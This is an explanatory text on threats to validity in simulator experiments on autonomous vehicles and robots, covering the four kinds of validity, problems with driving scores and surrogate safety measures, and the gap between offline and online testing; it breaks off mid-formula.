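# Validity threats in simulator experiments on learning-enabled autonomous systems

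## Simulator experiments and the four kinds of validity

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a vehicle, drone or robot that acts without a human operator and has at least one component trained on data. Before developers let such a system onto a road or a factory floor, they usually test it in a simulator, a program that computes what the system would sense and how its surroundings would respond to its actions. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, cost little, and let engineers replay the seconds before an impact as often as they like. Researchers use simulation results to conclude that one driving model is safer than another, that a new test method finds more faults than an old one, or that a system is fit for use.

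A threat to validity is a specific reason why a conclusion drawn from an experiment might be wrong. Researchers sort these threats under four headings: construct, internal, conclusion and external validity. The headings come from research on schools and social programmes, where the subjects were people, so they need to be adapted somewhat before they apply to a car in a simulator.

### What happens in a simulator experiment

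The system under test is the driving model, robot policy or full software stack whose behaviour the researchers want to measure. They test it in a scenario, which specifies a place, a route, the weather, and what other road users do. A run is one execution of one scenario with one system. A scenario may have only a few variables. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide test runs between a fast simulator and a realistic one. Its emergency-braking tests varied only three numbers: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian started to cross the road.

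A simulator run is a closed-loop test because the system's actions change what it senses next. The simulator renders a camera image or laser scan from the car's current position, and the system responds with steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator's physics engine then moves the car and other road users, and the simulator renders the next image or scan from the car's new position.

In an open-loop test, the system's steering does not affect the images it receives next. Researchers feed it recorded images and measure how far its steering departs from the recorded human steering. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, liken this kind of check to unit testing in ordinary software, useful for spotting badly trained models early. An open-loop test cannot show how errors build up. In a closed-loop test, a car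 that steers half a degree too far left gets a slightly unusual view of the road in the next frame, and it may steer worse as a result, or recover. Timing also matters in a closed loop, because a command that arrives a tenth of a second late acts on a car that has already moved.

Researchers can write scenarios by hand, but many use a test generator, a program that samples scenarios or searches for ones in which the system may fail. The simplest kind draws each scenario's numbers at random. For *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues used a genetic search, which runs a first batch of scenarios, keeps those in which the car came closest to failing, recombines and perturbs their numbers to make a new batch, and repeats until the time budget runs out. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a reinforcement-learning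 agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent changed the car's surroundings as it drove and was rewarded for pushing the car towards breaking its requirements.

An oracle is any rule or instrument that decides whether the system passed a run. In the *SimFusion* highway tests, a run failed if the car came within half a metre of another vehicle or missed its goal by more than two metres. Such rules are hard to write for open traffic, because nobody can list the correct behaviour for every situation in advance. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* by comparing pairs of runs. For example, a car that meets the same pedestrian in clear weather and in fog should drive more slowly in the fog. A pair of runs that breaks this relation counts against the system even if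 no collision follows.

The *Simulator Ensembles* paper defines a search-based test as a tuple P = (T, D, F, O). T is the system under test. D, a subset of ℝⁿ, is the space of possible scenarios, each a list of n numbers. The fitness function F: D → ℝᵐ gives each scenario m scores for how close the run came to failure, and the oracle O: ℝᵐ → {0, 1} turns those scores into a pass or a fail. For a lane-keeping system, a point in D describes a road, F is the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane, and O returns a failure when that distance exceeds a threshold.

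The tuple doesn't include the simulator, although the simulator produces every value of F. F is also a function, so it has one value per scenario, but simulators sometimes produce different values for the same scenario on different runs. Sorokin and colleagues dealt with the first problem by giving each simulator its own fitness function, and the second by rerunning the failures they found.

### Types of system and simulator

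Driving systems come in two main designs. A modular stack splits the work among components for perception, prediction, planning and control, some of them learned and some hand-written. Autoware Mini, one of the two stacks in *SimFusion*, is modular and also drives a Lexus at the University of Tartu. An end-to-end network goes from sensor data to steering commands or a planned path in one learned step. The distinction is not sharp. Wu and colleagues describe InterFuser, a research driver, as an end-to-end controller, while Yousefizadeh and colleagues describe it as a driving system that incorporates neural-network modules.

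Robots and drones often run a policy, a network that turns camera images and readings of joint positions or airspeed into movements of an arm, legs or rotors. For these systems, the scenario specifies objects, their positions and the lighting instead of traffic, and the oracle might check whether a cup ended up on a shelf.

Simulators differ mainly in fidelity, or how closely they reproduce the sensing, physics and behaviour that matter for the result. Game-engine simulators such as CARLA and BeamNG render detailed images and model the physics of the vehicle. Lightweight simulators such as CommonRoad and MetaDrive leave much of this out, typically giving the system the true positions of other road users and moving the car by simple geometry. Sorokin and colleagues found that the lightweight simulators in their experiments ran tests 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed ones. But if the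 simulator supplies a pedestrian's true position, a system whose camera network misses pedestrians at dusk will still brake on time, and the test will not reveal the fault. A neural or learned simulator is a network trained on recorded drives or robot movements, which generates the next sensor images from the previous ones and the system's latest action. Its images can look very realistic, but how well it reproduces an unusual situation depends on what the recordings contained.

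### Two models, 100 scenarios, four questions

In a hypothetical study, models A and B each drive the same 100 scenarios once in one simulator. A collides in 10 scenarios and B in 16, so the researchers conclude that A is safer.

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) ties each of the four kinds of validity to a question that researchers face when interpreting a causal study. All four questions apply to the claim "A is safer".

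Construct validity concerns whether the quantity researchers record measures the concept they are studying, called the construct. Here the construct is safe driving, and the recorded quantity is the number of runs with a collision. A model that stops abruptly at every junction will have few collisions but will endanger the traffic behind it. The count may also give a scraped kerb the same weight as a pedestrian's death. The label "A" needs the same scrutiny, because the system that drove may have been A combined with a particular controller and a particular set of speed limits.

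Internal validity concerns whether the factor under study caused the observed difference. Suppose A ran on a fast machine and B on a slow one, so that B's steering commands reached the simulated car late. The difference in collisions would be real and repeatable, but the difference in machines may have caused it. A confound is a difference like this one, between the compared conditions but other than the one under study.

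The difference between the models could also be due to chance. Suppose that both had the same 13 per cent chance of colliding in any scenario, and that their outcomes were independent of each other. A gap of six or more collisions in either direction would still appear in about one such study in four. This figure depends on which scenarios the collisions occurred in. The evidence favouring A is much stronger if B collided in all ten scenarios where A did, plus six more, than if the two models collided in entirely different scenarios. Conclusion validity concerns whether a difference exists and how large it is. Researchers can err by reporting a difference that does not exist or by missing one that does.

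External validity concerns whether the result holds under other conditions. The 100 scenarios may all take place in dry weather in one simulated town. A's advantage could disappear in rain, in a simulator with different tyre physics, or among drivers who cut in more often.

The answers to these questions depend on each other. If the gap between A and B is due to chance, there is no cause to look for; if the slow machine produced it, nobody should expect it to carry over to the road. Study design also involves trade-offs between the questions. Shadish and colleagues write that "every solution to a problem tends to create new problems." For example, fixing the weather, the town and the traffic removes noise, which makes a real difference easier to detect, but the results then provide less evidence about other towns.

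To judge whether a threat matters, Shadish and colleagues suggest asking three questions: how it would apply in this case, whether there is evidence that it is plausible rather than just possible, and whether it works in the same direction as the observed effect. The slow machine would apply by making the steering late. Evidence of plausibility should come from the logs, which may record delays of two milliseconds or two hundred. The direction depends on which model ran on the slow machine. If A did and still collided less often, the delay cannot explain A's lead, and the reported lead is, if anything, too small.

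### How the scheme reached software engineering

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the terms internal and external validity in 1957. In 1963, Campbell and Stanley used them in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a chapter for people who study teaching, to check 16 experimental designs against 12 threats, eight internal and four external. Internal validity is about whether the treatment made a difference in this specific experiment, and they called it the "basic minimum without which any experiment is uninterpretable". External validity concerns the populations, settings and variables to which the effect would generalise. According to Shadish and colleagues, Campbell later explained that he partly wanted to correct students who believed, from the statistics of the 1950s, that random assignment took care of everything.

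Thomas Cook and Campbell expanded the two kinds of validity into four in 1979. They separated the statistical question of whether treatment and outcome vary together from the question of cause. They also distinguished two kinds of generalisation: from what a researcher did and measured to the concepts behind it (construct validity), and from the people, places and times in a study to others (external validity). The 2002 book kept the four kinds and broadened the last two. Construct validity now covers a study's settings and subjects as well as its treatments and measures. This suits simulator work, where the claim that a simulated junction represents "urban driving" needs as much defence as the claim that a collision count represents safety.

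Some of the 1963 threats do not apply to a driving model with fixed weights, because it does not grow tired, hungry or older between the first scenario and the last. Others carry over almost unchanged. Campbell and Stanley's "instrumentation", a change in the calibration of the measuring instrument, covers a simulator update installed between A's runs and B's. Their "statistical regression" occurs when researchers pick scenarios because a model did extremely badly in them once, in a simulator with some randomness, and the model then does better the second time. Shadish and colleagues regard such lists as aids to thinking that should change with experience, and simulator studies clearly need to add threats that educational psychologists had no reason to consider in 1963.

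Software engineers mostly learned the four kinds of validity from a textbook, *Experimentation in Software Engineering*, now in a new edition (Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, 2024). *Threats to Validity in Empirical Software Security Research*, by Cruzes and ben Othmane, traces the four kinds back through Cook and Campbell to Campbell and Stanley. A second source is Per Runeson and Martin Höst's 2009 guidelines for case studies, which list construct, internal and external validity but replace conclusion validity with reliability. Gren (2018), in *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards*, explains reliability as repeatability or consistency, meaning that repeating a measurement should give the same result. When one paper on simulated driving uses "reliability" and another uses "conclusion validity", the two terms usually come from different traditions, which overlap but are not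 identical.

### Classifying a threat by the inference it breaks

Researchers who use the same four headings still disagree about which threats belong under each. Randomness in the simulator is the best example. *Simulator Ensembles* treats flaky simulation conditions, those that make a test pass on one run and fail on the next, as a threat to internal validity. Wu and colleagues list the "inherent randomness of the simulator" under conclusion validity. *SimFusion* lists simulator flakiness under construct validity. Lev Sorokin and Andrea Stocco co-wrote both *Simulator Ensembles* and *SimFusion*, so the classification differs even between papers that share authors.

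Teaching material is no more consistent. In the lecture slides *Validity Evaluation*, Cantone (2018) puts random disturbances from outside the experiment under conclusion validity and lists violated assumptions of statistical tests under both conclusion and construct validity. Cruzes and ben Othmane put noise in the experimental set-up under internal validity and unreliable measurements under conclusion validity.

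Shadish and colleagues start from this definition: "Validity is a property of inferences." It does not belong to designs, methods or instruments. Their opening example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out that Hans was responding to unintended cues from the people asking. Observers had counted the taps correctly but wrongly inferred that Hans was doing arithmetic. Gren finds the same view in psychological testing, where Samuel Messick held that the interpretation of a score needs to be valid, not the test itself. The claim "CARLA is a valid simulator" is therefore incomplete unless we say what we want to infer from the simulator.

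A threat should be classified by the inference it breaks rather than by its cause, because a single cause, such as randomness, can break any of the four inferences in the study of A and B.

| What the randomness does | Inference it breaks | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| It affects both models alike, and a rerun of the same 100 scenarios gives 13 collisions for A and 12 for B | A and B differ | Conclusion |
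| It affects B more, because B's runs shared a busy machine | The model caused the difference | Internal |
| It causes crashes that no driver could avoid, such as a parked car that the physics engine throws into the lane | A collision indicates unsafe driving | Construct |
| It comes from one simulator's timing, and A's lead disappears in another simulator | The difference holds elsewhere | External |

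The classification matters because each kind of threat needs a different remedy. More runs and a suitable statistical test address the threat in the first row. They don't help with the second, because a thousand runs of B on the busy machine only give a very precise estimate of how B drives on a busy machine. Removing that threat requires running both models under the same load. The third requires inspecting the recorded crashes, and the fourth requires using another simulator.

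Wu and colleagues chose the right heading by this rule, since they repeated each execution 100 times and applied statistical tests, which protects the inference that a difference exists. *SimFusion* also chose the right heading, since it reran scenarios with inconsistent outcomes to make sure that the failures it counted were real. *Simulator Ensembles* similarly reran failing tests to remove the flaky ones, so the rule would move its entry from internal to construct validity. However, the study compared methods of generating tests, and if flaky failures had inflated one method's score more than another's, the causal claim would have been in danger too. The threat would then belong under both headings, and the study would have to show both that the failures were real and that the noise had affected the compared methods equally.

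## Choosing a measure that captures safety

The researchers who compared models A and B drew a conclusion about safety from the number of runs with a collision. Before the first run, they could have taken four steps to find out how well that number could support their conclusion.

1. Define the concept. Safe driving might mean that the car harms nobody and forces nobody into an emergency manoeuvre, wherever a competent driver could have avoided both.
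2. List what would count for and against it. Hitting a cyclist counts against it, and so does making a cyclist swerve. Stopping in front of a fallen tree counts for it. Stopping for no reason on a fast road counts against it, even if nobody happens to be behind.
3. Choose a quantity that the simulator can record, and note which parts of the definition it leaves out. If the simulated traffic follows fixed paths, no cyclist ever swerves, and half of the definition above goes unmeasured.
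4. Test the quantity on cases whose right answer is already known.

The fourth step takes very little effort. A car that never starts moving will collide in hardly any of the 100 scenarios, so a collision count would rank it above A and B. A driver scripted to hold its course whatever is in front of it should rank last on any measure of safety, and a careful human driver should rank near the top. If the measure puts these three in the wrong order, more runs will not fix it.

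### The CARLA driving score

Benchmarks built on the CARLA simulator usually rank driving models by a single number:

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

Route completion is the percentage of a fixed route that the car covers. The infraction penalty is a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks when the car collides, breaks a traffic rule or blocks the road.

Suppose an obstacle closes the road 40 per cent of the way along the route. A car that stops there scores at most 40. If a collision multiplies the score by 0.6, a car that pushes the obstacle aside and drives on to the end scores 60. In general, if c is the fraction of the route before the obstacle and p is the penalty factor for a collision, the car that pushes through scores higher whenever p is greater than c. But c depends only on where the designer put the obstacle, and if it were 70 per cent of the way along, the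 car that stops there would score higher.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, in effect ran a known-answer test of the score. They parked two cars on opposite shoulders of a road in CARLA and moved them closer together in 12 steps, from a free corridor of 3.64 metres to none at all. Seven driving agents drove each width three times, with a different traffic seed each time. The agents' car has a body 1.84 metres wide, and Bulat and colleagues classed the four narrowest widths, from 0 to 2.07 metres, as blocked. The agent should stop at those widths, so there are 12 runs per agent in which the correct behaviour is known.

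| Agent | Mean score, passable widths | Mean score, blocked widths | Stopped (of 12) | Made contact (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 75.5 | 52.2 | 0 | 12 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 3 | 6 |
| TF++ | 78.1 | 40.6 | 12 | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 87.7 | 39.2 | 11 | 1 |
| TFv6 | 76.9 | 39.1 | 12 | 0 |
| Rule-based expert | 69.9 | 37.8 | 12 | 0 |
| BridgeDrive | 76.0 | 36.1 | 0 | 12 |

SimLingo, which combines a language model with a driving model, hit the parked cars in all 12 runs and got the highest mean score. The three agents that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. BridgeDrive also hit the cars every time, once pushing one of them 55 metres, but had the lowest mean score. Agents that ram the cars therefore do not consistently score higher. A ramming agent's score depends on how far it gets afterwards and how many infractions it collects on the way. In one matched pair of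 runs, with the corridor fully closed and the same traffic seed, TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive drove on past the blockage and scored 54.5.

A second set of scenarios had a different problem. A vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left at least 2.32 metres, enough to pass. The expert, a scripted driver that reads the true positions of objects from the simulator, touched the machine in all 36 of its runs, yet its average score of 63.5 was higher than those of TFv6, BridgeDrive and TF++. TF++ had the lowest average, 50.8, although it was the only one of the four that ever passed the machine cleanly. Its low score is partly fair, because it also refused to pass in 25 of its 36 runs when the way was open. But readers cannot tell from a single score whether a driver was too cautious or steered badly.

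The driving score is still useful for measuring progress along a route, discounted for infractions. But researchers can't assume that a higher score means safer driving.

### Commitment, competence and decision accuracy

Bulat and colleagues replaced the score with two curves. Let x be the width of the corridor. For each run, G is 1 if the agent attempts the passage and 0 if it does not, and C is 1 if the agent gets through without contact. Commitment is the probability of an attempt, and competence is the probability of a clean pass:

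P_go(x) = Pr(G = 1 | x)

P_clean(x) = Pr(C = 1 | x)

A failure boundary is the width at which a curve crosses one half, and the two curves with their boundaries make up a failure-boundary profile. TFv6's boundaries were 2.82 metres for commitment and 2.84 metres for competence, so it tried the corridor at about the widths it could manage. BridgeDrive and SimLingo attempted every width, including the closed corridor, but passed cleanly only from 2.90 and 3.38 metres respectively. The gap between the two curves is the range in which an agent keeps trying something it can no longer do, which is easier for a developer to act on than a score of 67.8.

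To summarise an agent in one number, they defined decision accuracy:

DA = ½ × [Pr(G = 1 and C = 1 | passable) + Pr(G = 0 | blocked)]

The first term is the share of passable cases that the agent passes cleanly, and the second is the share of blocked cases in which it stops. An agent that always stops scores 0.5, while one that always goes scores at most 0.5, and its score drops with each passable case in which it makes contact.

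Suppose that the road was blocked in 20 of the 100 scenarios given to A and B. A stopped in all 20. In the 80 open scenarios it passed cleanly 40 times, refused 30 times and collided 10 times, so its decision accuracy is ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. B passed cleanly in all 80 open scenarios but drove into the obstacle in 16 of the 20 blocked ones, so its decision accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0.2) = 0.60. The collision counts are still 10 and 16, but we now also know that the two models need different repairs, because A steers badly and hesitates on open roads, while B drives perfectly on open roads but usually fails to stop at blocked ones.

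Bulat and colleagues averaged decision accuracy over the corridor and two sets of left turns across oncoming traffic, where the right decision was sometimes to wait for a longer gap. The expert had the highest accuracy, 0.74, followed by TFv6 with 0.60, though their 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly. BridgeDrive had the lowest, 0.26, despite a mean driving score of 71.8 on the same scenarios. TF++ had the lowest driving score, 59.5, but a decision accuracy of 0.49. Agents that stopped for a parked car did not necessarily wait for a moving one. Of 29 gaps that were too short to use, the expert waited at 13, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3 and the other learned agents at none.

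Decision accuracy, the mean of the pass rate at passable gaps and the stop rate at blocked ones, can also mislead. In a simulated warehouse, Bulat and colleagues tested a robot before and after further training, on gaps between stacks of cartons that the training had not included. Before training, the robot passed cleanly in 11 of 35 attempts at passable gaps and stopped at all 15 blocked ones, for a decision accuracy of 0.66. After training of the whole network, it passed all 35 but drove into all 15 blocked gaps, for a decision accuracy of 0.50. Averaged across all three warehouse layouts, however, decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50. A developer who looked only at that average would have recorded an improvement in a robot that no longer stopped. Both rates need to be reported alongside their mean.

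The labels "passable" and "blocked" depend on thresholds that Bulat and colleagues set and reported. For a corridor to count as passable, they required a width of 2.30 metres, enough for the car's body plus an allowance for mirrors and a margin on each side. The widest corridor they labelled blocked was 2.07 metres, which is still wider than the car, and PlanT 2.0 drove through it three times without contact. They excluded those three runs from decision accuracy. The exclusion is defensible if "blocked" means that a prudent driver would not try the corridor, but odd if it means that the car does not fit.

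The label for oncoming traffic is even looser. A gap counted as usable if the car could cross from a standstill with half a second to spare while accelerating at its peak recorded rate of 7.04 metres per second squared. A car that sustained that rate would reach 100 km/h in about four seconds, so a cautious driver could reasonably decline some of the gaps labelled usable.

Bulat and colleagues checked how much the ranking depends on these choices by varying the half-second margin between zero and one second and, separately, relabelling the 2.07-metre corridor as passable. The expert and TFv6 stayed first and second, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive stayed at the bottom, so those positions look solid. The agents in between changed places, which means their order depends partly on the thresholds.

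The formula also fixes the relative weights of different failures, and no threshold controls them. It penalises an agent as much for refusing an open road as for scraping a car on it, and as much for a light touch as for pushing a parked car 55 metres. Someone whose concept of safety includes the severity of harm would have to add severity to the formula.

### Surrogates for a crash

Collisions are often too rare to distinguish between two good models, so researchers record how close each run came to a collision. Quantities that stand in for harm in this way are called surrogate measures. Each of the common ones is misleading in some ordinary situations.

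Minimum distance is the smallest gap between the car and anything else during a run. It doesn't account for speed, even though passing 30 centimetres from a parked van is unremarkable at walking pace and alarming at 80 km/h. A fixed limit can also make success impossible. If the half-metre limit from the *SimFusion* highway tests were applied to obstacles in a corridor 2.32 metres wide, a car 1.84 metres wide would fail even if it drove exactly down the middle, with 24 centimetres on either side. But a measure that ignores distance can miss dangerous driving. When Bulat and colleagues narrowed a corridor with street barriers, 15 of the 42 clean passes by TFv6, TF++ and BridgeDrive cleared a barrier by less than the 13 centimetres allowed for a mirror. Those runs earned driving scores of 86 to 97, although a real car might have lost a mirror in some of them.

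Time to collision divides the gap to the vehicle ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing. It accounts only for relative speed, so a car following two metres behind a lorry at 100 km/h has an infinite time to collision as long as both hold that speed. The car travels two metres in less than a tenth of a second, so it could easily hit the lorry if the lorry braked. A car rolling up to a queue at a red light at 20 km/h has a time to collision of under two seconds when it is ten metres away, even though this is normal, safe driving.

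Leaving the lane is the usual measure for systems that only steer. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, recorded the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane and treated anything below about a metre as acceptable. They found that two runs with poor steering passed only because the road was too short for the car to drift further. Because this maximum can only grow as a run goes on, it is not comparable between runs of different lengths. The measure can also penalise good driving, such as crossing the line to give a cyclist room.

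Cumulative reward is the total points a learning system earns during a run. Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, used it to evaluate a method for getting stuck cars moving again. Their learned driver was paired with rules that took over and reversed the car when it stalled. The reward included points for speed, a bonus for moving during a recovery and a penalty of 20 for a collision. At a simulated roundabout, mean reward rose by 74 per cent, from 56.6 for the original driver to 98.6 for the new system, while collisions rose by 607 per cent, from 0.75 per episode to about 5.3.

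Fatima and colleagues noticed the conflict and calculated a net figure, which works out as the gain in reward minus 20 points for every additional collision. By that reckoning the gain of 42 points becomes a loss of 49. The break-even price is a little over 9 points per collision: below it the new system is better, and above it the old one is. Nothing in the experiment can settle what a collision should cost. (The reward that trains a test generator has a similar weakness, because it can climb without leading to collisions.)

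They acknowledge this and other problems with their measures. They write that the reward is a hand-tuned proxy for driving quality and that other penalties could change the ranking. Their measure of time spent stalled can include legitimate slow driving. They counted a recovery as successful once the car exceeded a certain speed, regardless of which way it was facing or what was in front of it.

Finally, they acknowledge that the roundabout result cannot be attributed to "causal training" alone, the ingredient they most wanted to assess, because the comparison changed both the training method and the presence of the recovery rules. They point instead to a comparison in which both systems had the same recovery rules. There the newly trained driver travelled significantly farther in all three scenarios, and they found no significant difference in collisions. With 20 episodes per condition,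 that is weak evidence that the collision rates were equal. They also state that 3.95 to 5.60 collisions per episode is too many for safe deployment, a problem that readers could not have seen from the reward alone.

### Keeping the task apart from the danger

A measure that combines task success with safety will be misleading when a robot completes its task dangerously or fails without endangering anyone. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two robot policies on six simulated tasks, such as passing a block from one arm to the other. They introduced faults by hiding an object from the camera, delaying one arm, or swapping two objects in the written instruction. For every run, they recorded whether the robot completed the task and, separately, whether it broke a safety rule at any point.

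Each run also received one of six labels:

- The computing equipment failed, so the run supports no conclusion about the robot.
- The test was invalid, for example because the records did not confirm that the fault had taken effect.
- The fault took effect, but the robot never reached the situation it was meant to create.
- The robot failed in an ordinary way, without breaking a safety rule.
- The robot met the hazard and dealt with it safely.
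- The robot met the hazard and broke a safety rule.

In a first experiment with 1,600 faulty runs, the robots broke a safety rule in 699 and met the hazard without breaking one in 531. In the remaining 370, they failed the task without breaking a rule. A researcher who equated task failure with danger would have counted those 370 runs as unsafe. Treating every completed task as safe would have missed violations in a later experiment, where the robots broke a safety rule but still completed the task in 82 of 515 valid runs, about one in six.

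In one of these successes, Tian and colleagues had reversed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released an object in the wrong place, carried on, and ended with everything where the original task required. Tian and colleagues counted a placement as wrong if the release was more than 5 centimetres off horizontally or 3 centimetres vertically, and the earlier violation still counted at the end. Such a mistake would be dangerous with a pan of hot oil, but probably not with an empty container on a table. Recording success and violations separately stops a success from hiding a violation, but researchers still have to show that the violations are hazards. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cover only what can be observed in the simulator, which excludes long-term effects and any physical quantity it does not model.

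They did include a known-answer test. Each of the 1,600 faulty runs had a twin in which the fault changed nothing, and none of the twins produced a false report of a safety failure. This is only partly reassuring, because their definition of a safety failure requires that the robot first met the hazard created by the fault, and a twin without an effective fault contains no such hazard. The twins may therefore have had little chance of raising a false alarm. The twins also cannot show how many real violations the rules missed. Measuring that would require staging violations on purpose and counting how many the rules caught.

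### Open-loop error as a stand-in for closed-loop safety

The cheapest surrogate, because it needs no simulated driving, is the average steering error in an open-loop test:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|

Here θᵢ is the recorded steering angle for image i, θ̂ᵢ is the angle the network predicts, n is the number of images, and MAE is the mean absolute error. The papers on this subject call such a test offline and a closed-loop test online.

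Ul Haq and colleagues tested three publicly available steering networks online and offline on the same 90 simulated scenarios. They needed roughly equivalent failure limits for the two tests. Online, a run failed if the car strayed about a metre from the centre of its lane. Offline, it failed if the mean error reached 2.5 degrees. They matched the limits this way because a car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 22 metres in 2.7 seconds, and a heading 2.5 degrees off over that distance puts it a metre to the side. The limits match only for that speed and duration.

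The two verdicts disagreed in 45.5, 63.3 and 60.0 per cent of scenarios for the three networks. Pooling their counts shows where the disagreement lay:

| | Car stayed near the centre | Car strayed too far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline error below the limit | 44 | 150 | 194 |
| Offline error at or above the limit | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 46 | 224 | 270 |

The offline test missed 150 of the 224 failures. Of the 76 alarms it raised, 74 were correct, and the two exceptions were the runs on roads that were too short. This precision of 97 per cent should be compared with the networks' failure rate of 83 per cent across all runs. A low offline error was poor evidence that a run would pass online, since 77 per cent of the runs that passed offline failed online.

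*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier study by the same group, found the same pattern with 50 scenarios and two of the networks. The offline and online verdicts differed in 44 per cent of cases for one network and 34 per cent for the other, and every difference was a failure that the offline test missed. In one example, the steering error stayed below one degree in every image, but in the online test the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The researchers attributed this to small errors accumulating in a closed loop.

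Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, suspected that the earlier study's result was partly due to its experimental design. That study took the correct steering angles from the simulator's autopilot as it drove its own path. A network that drifts off that path sees different images from those the autopilot saw, so the autopilot's angles are a poor reference for the moments that matter for safety. Averaging over a whole scenario also dilutes the error. If a network steers within half a degree for 57 seconds and is then 20 degrees out for 3 seconds, its mean error is at most about 1.5 degrees, well within the limit.

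They repeated the comparison with a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track and with a simulated copy of both. They trained two network designs separately for each setting. To make the cars fail, they corrupted the camera images with effects such as fog, blur and noise. They calculated the offline error only over the three seconds before the car left the road. They took the correct steering angle for each image from the most similar image recorded while a human drove the same part of the track. For each network, they compared 18 failing runs with 18 normal ones.

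This time the two kinds of test agreed in 94 and 100 per cent of cases for the two simulated networks, and in 83 and 86 per cent for the physical ones. When Stocco and colleagues went back to averaging over whole scenarios in the simulator, the offline test missed 11 of 18 failures for one network and 9 of 18 for the other. (Their text also gives disagreement rates of 50 and 22 per cent, which do not fit these counts.) The choice of images and labels clearly made a large difference.

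The replication still does not show that an offline test could replace driving. Researchers can identify the three seconds before a failure only after running the closed-loop test and seeing the car leave the road. The comparison is also confounded because all of the failing runs and none of the normal runs had corrupted images, so a high error may indicate corrupted images as much as an impending failure. The comparison included no laps in which the images were corrupted but the car stayed on the road, which would have separated the two explanations.

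Tests on the physical car also produced false alarms, four for one network and five for the other. In one case, the network turned the wheel fully on a bend where the human driver had steered moderately. The car got round safely, but the offline error was large because it measures agreement with a particular driver, and there is usually more than one safe way round a bend.

The same problem came up later on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives on which researchers had been ranking driving models by how closely their planned paths matched the recorded ones. In 2023 Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues reported that a simple network with no camera or laser input, given little more than the car's own recent motion, could match or beat models that processed the whole scene. Zhiqi Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the driving in nuScenes is so simple that the car's current motion largely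 determines the recorded path. The network without sensors is a useful known-answer test because a driver that cannot see is unsafe, so a measure that ranks it near the top is not measuring safety.

Offline error is informative when it is large and the recorded answers suit the images. A network that is badly wrong on ordinary images will very probably drive badly, and finding that out offline saves simulator time, which was as much as 20 or 30 minutes per scenario in the experiments by Ul Haq and colleagues. Offline error can also help locate a fault after a closed-loop run has failed, which is the use that the replication supports best. A small error does not justify skipping the closed-loop test, and a small difference in error between A and B is weak evidence of which is safer. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, under which the offline result could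 safely replace the online one. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no rule that predicted agreement with a probability above 71 per cent.

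## Deciding whether a recorded failure is a real one

When the simulator records 10 collisions for A and 16 for B, each of those 26 results is produced in three steps. The physics engine updates the position and speed of every object many times a second. A virtual sensor reads those positions and issues an event when, for example, two bodies touch. A rule then compares the event, or a measured distance, with a threshold and returns a pass or a fail.

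A recorded failure may be false because the scenario was impossible or illegal, no driver could have avoided the collision, the simulator malfunctioned, or the threshold for failure was arbitrary. A test can also pass a run that was plainly dangerous.

### Scenarios that could not happen

Test generators choose parameter values, and some combinations describe impossible situations, such as two cars starting in the same place. The method in *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) rejects overlapping start positions before simulating them. In *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024) built similar rules into AVASTRA, a test generator that places vehicles and pedestrians around a moving car. These rules limit pedestrians to 1.4 metres per second and prevent the time of day from jumping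 from night to noon between consecutive steps.

Offline numerical checks miss defects that appear only once the physics simulation starts. Bulat and colleagues considered 23 roadside objects for one set of scenarios. Two failed the offline checks. Seven more passed them all but then tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road. They found these seven by loading each object into the simulator, letting it settle and measuring how far it had moved. Some defects still got through. In one scenario a vending machine fell over in every run before any car arrived, and in another the oncoming cars, which started 0.45 seconds apart, crashed into each other.

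Scenarios that involve illegal driving need more careful judgment, because real drivers break the law. A van that runs a red light is a fair test of whether the systems under test check for cross traffic before pulling away. But a route that sends the tested car the wrong way down a one-way street is an unfair test, because the car can't follow it without breaking the law.

### Collisions that no driver could have avoided

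The easiest way for a test generator to produce a crash is to steer another car into the one under test. Researchers therefore need a rule for separating these crashes from genuine faults. Some design their scenarios so that such crashes can't occur. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the field, describes a study whose scenarios allowed only rear-end collisions caused by the tested car.

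Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used language models to write crash scenarios for CARLA and then examined the last two seconds before each collision. They called it avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had 5 metres of free space to the side, or if the clear distance ahead exceeded

d_stop = v²/(2a) + 1.5

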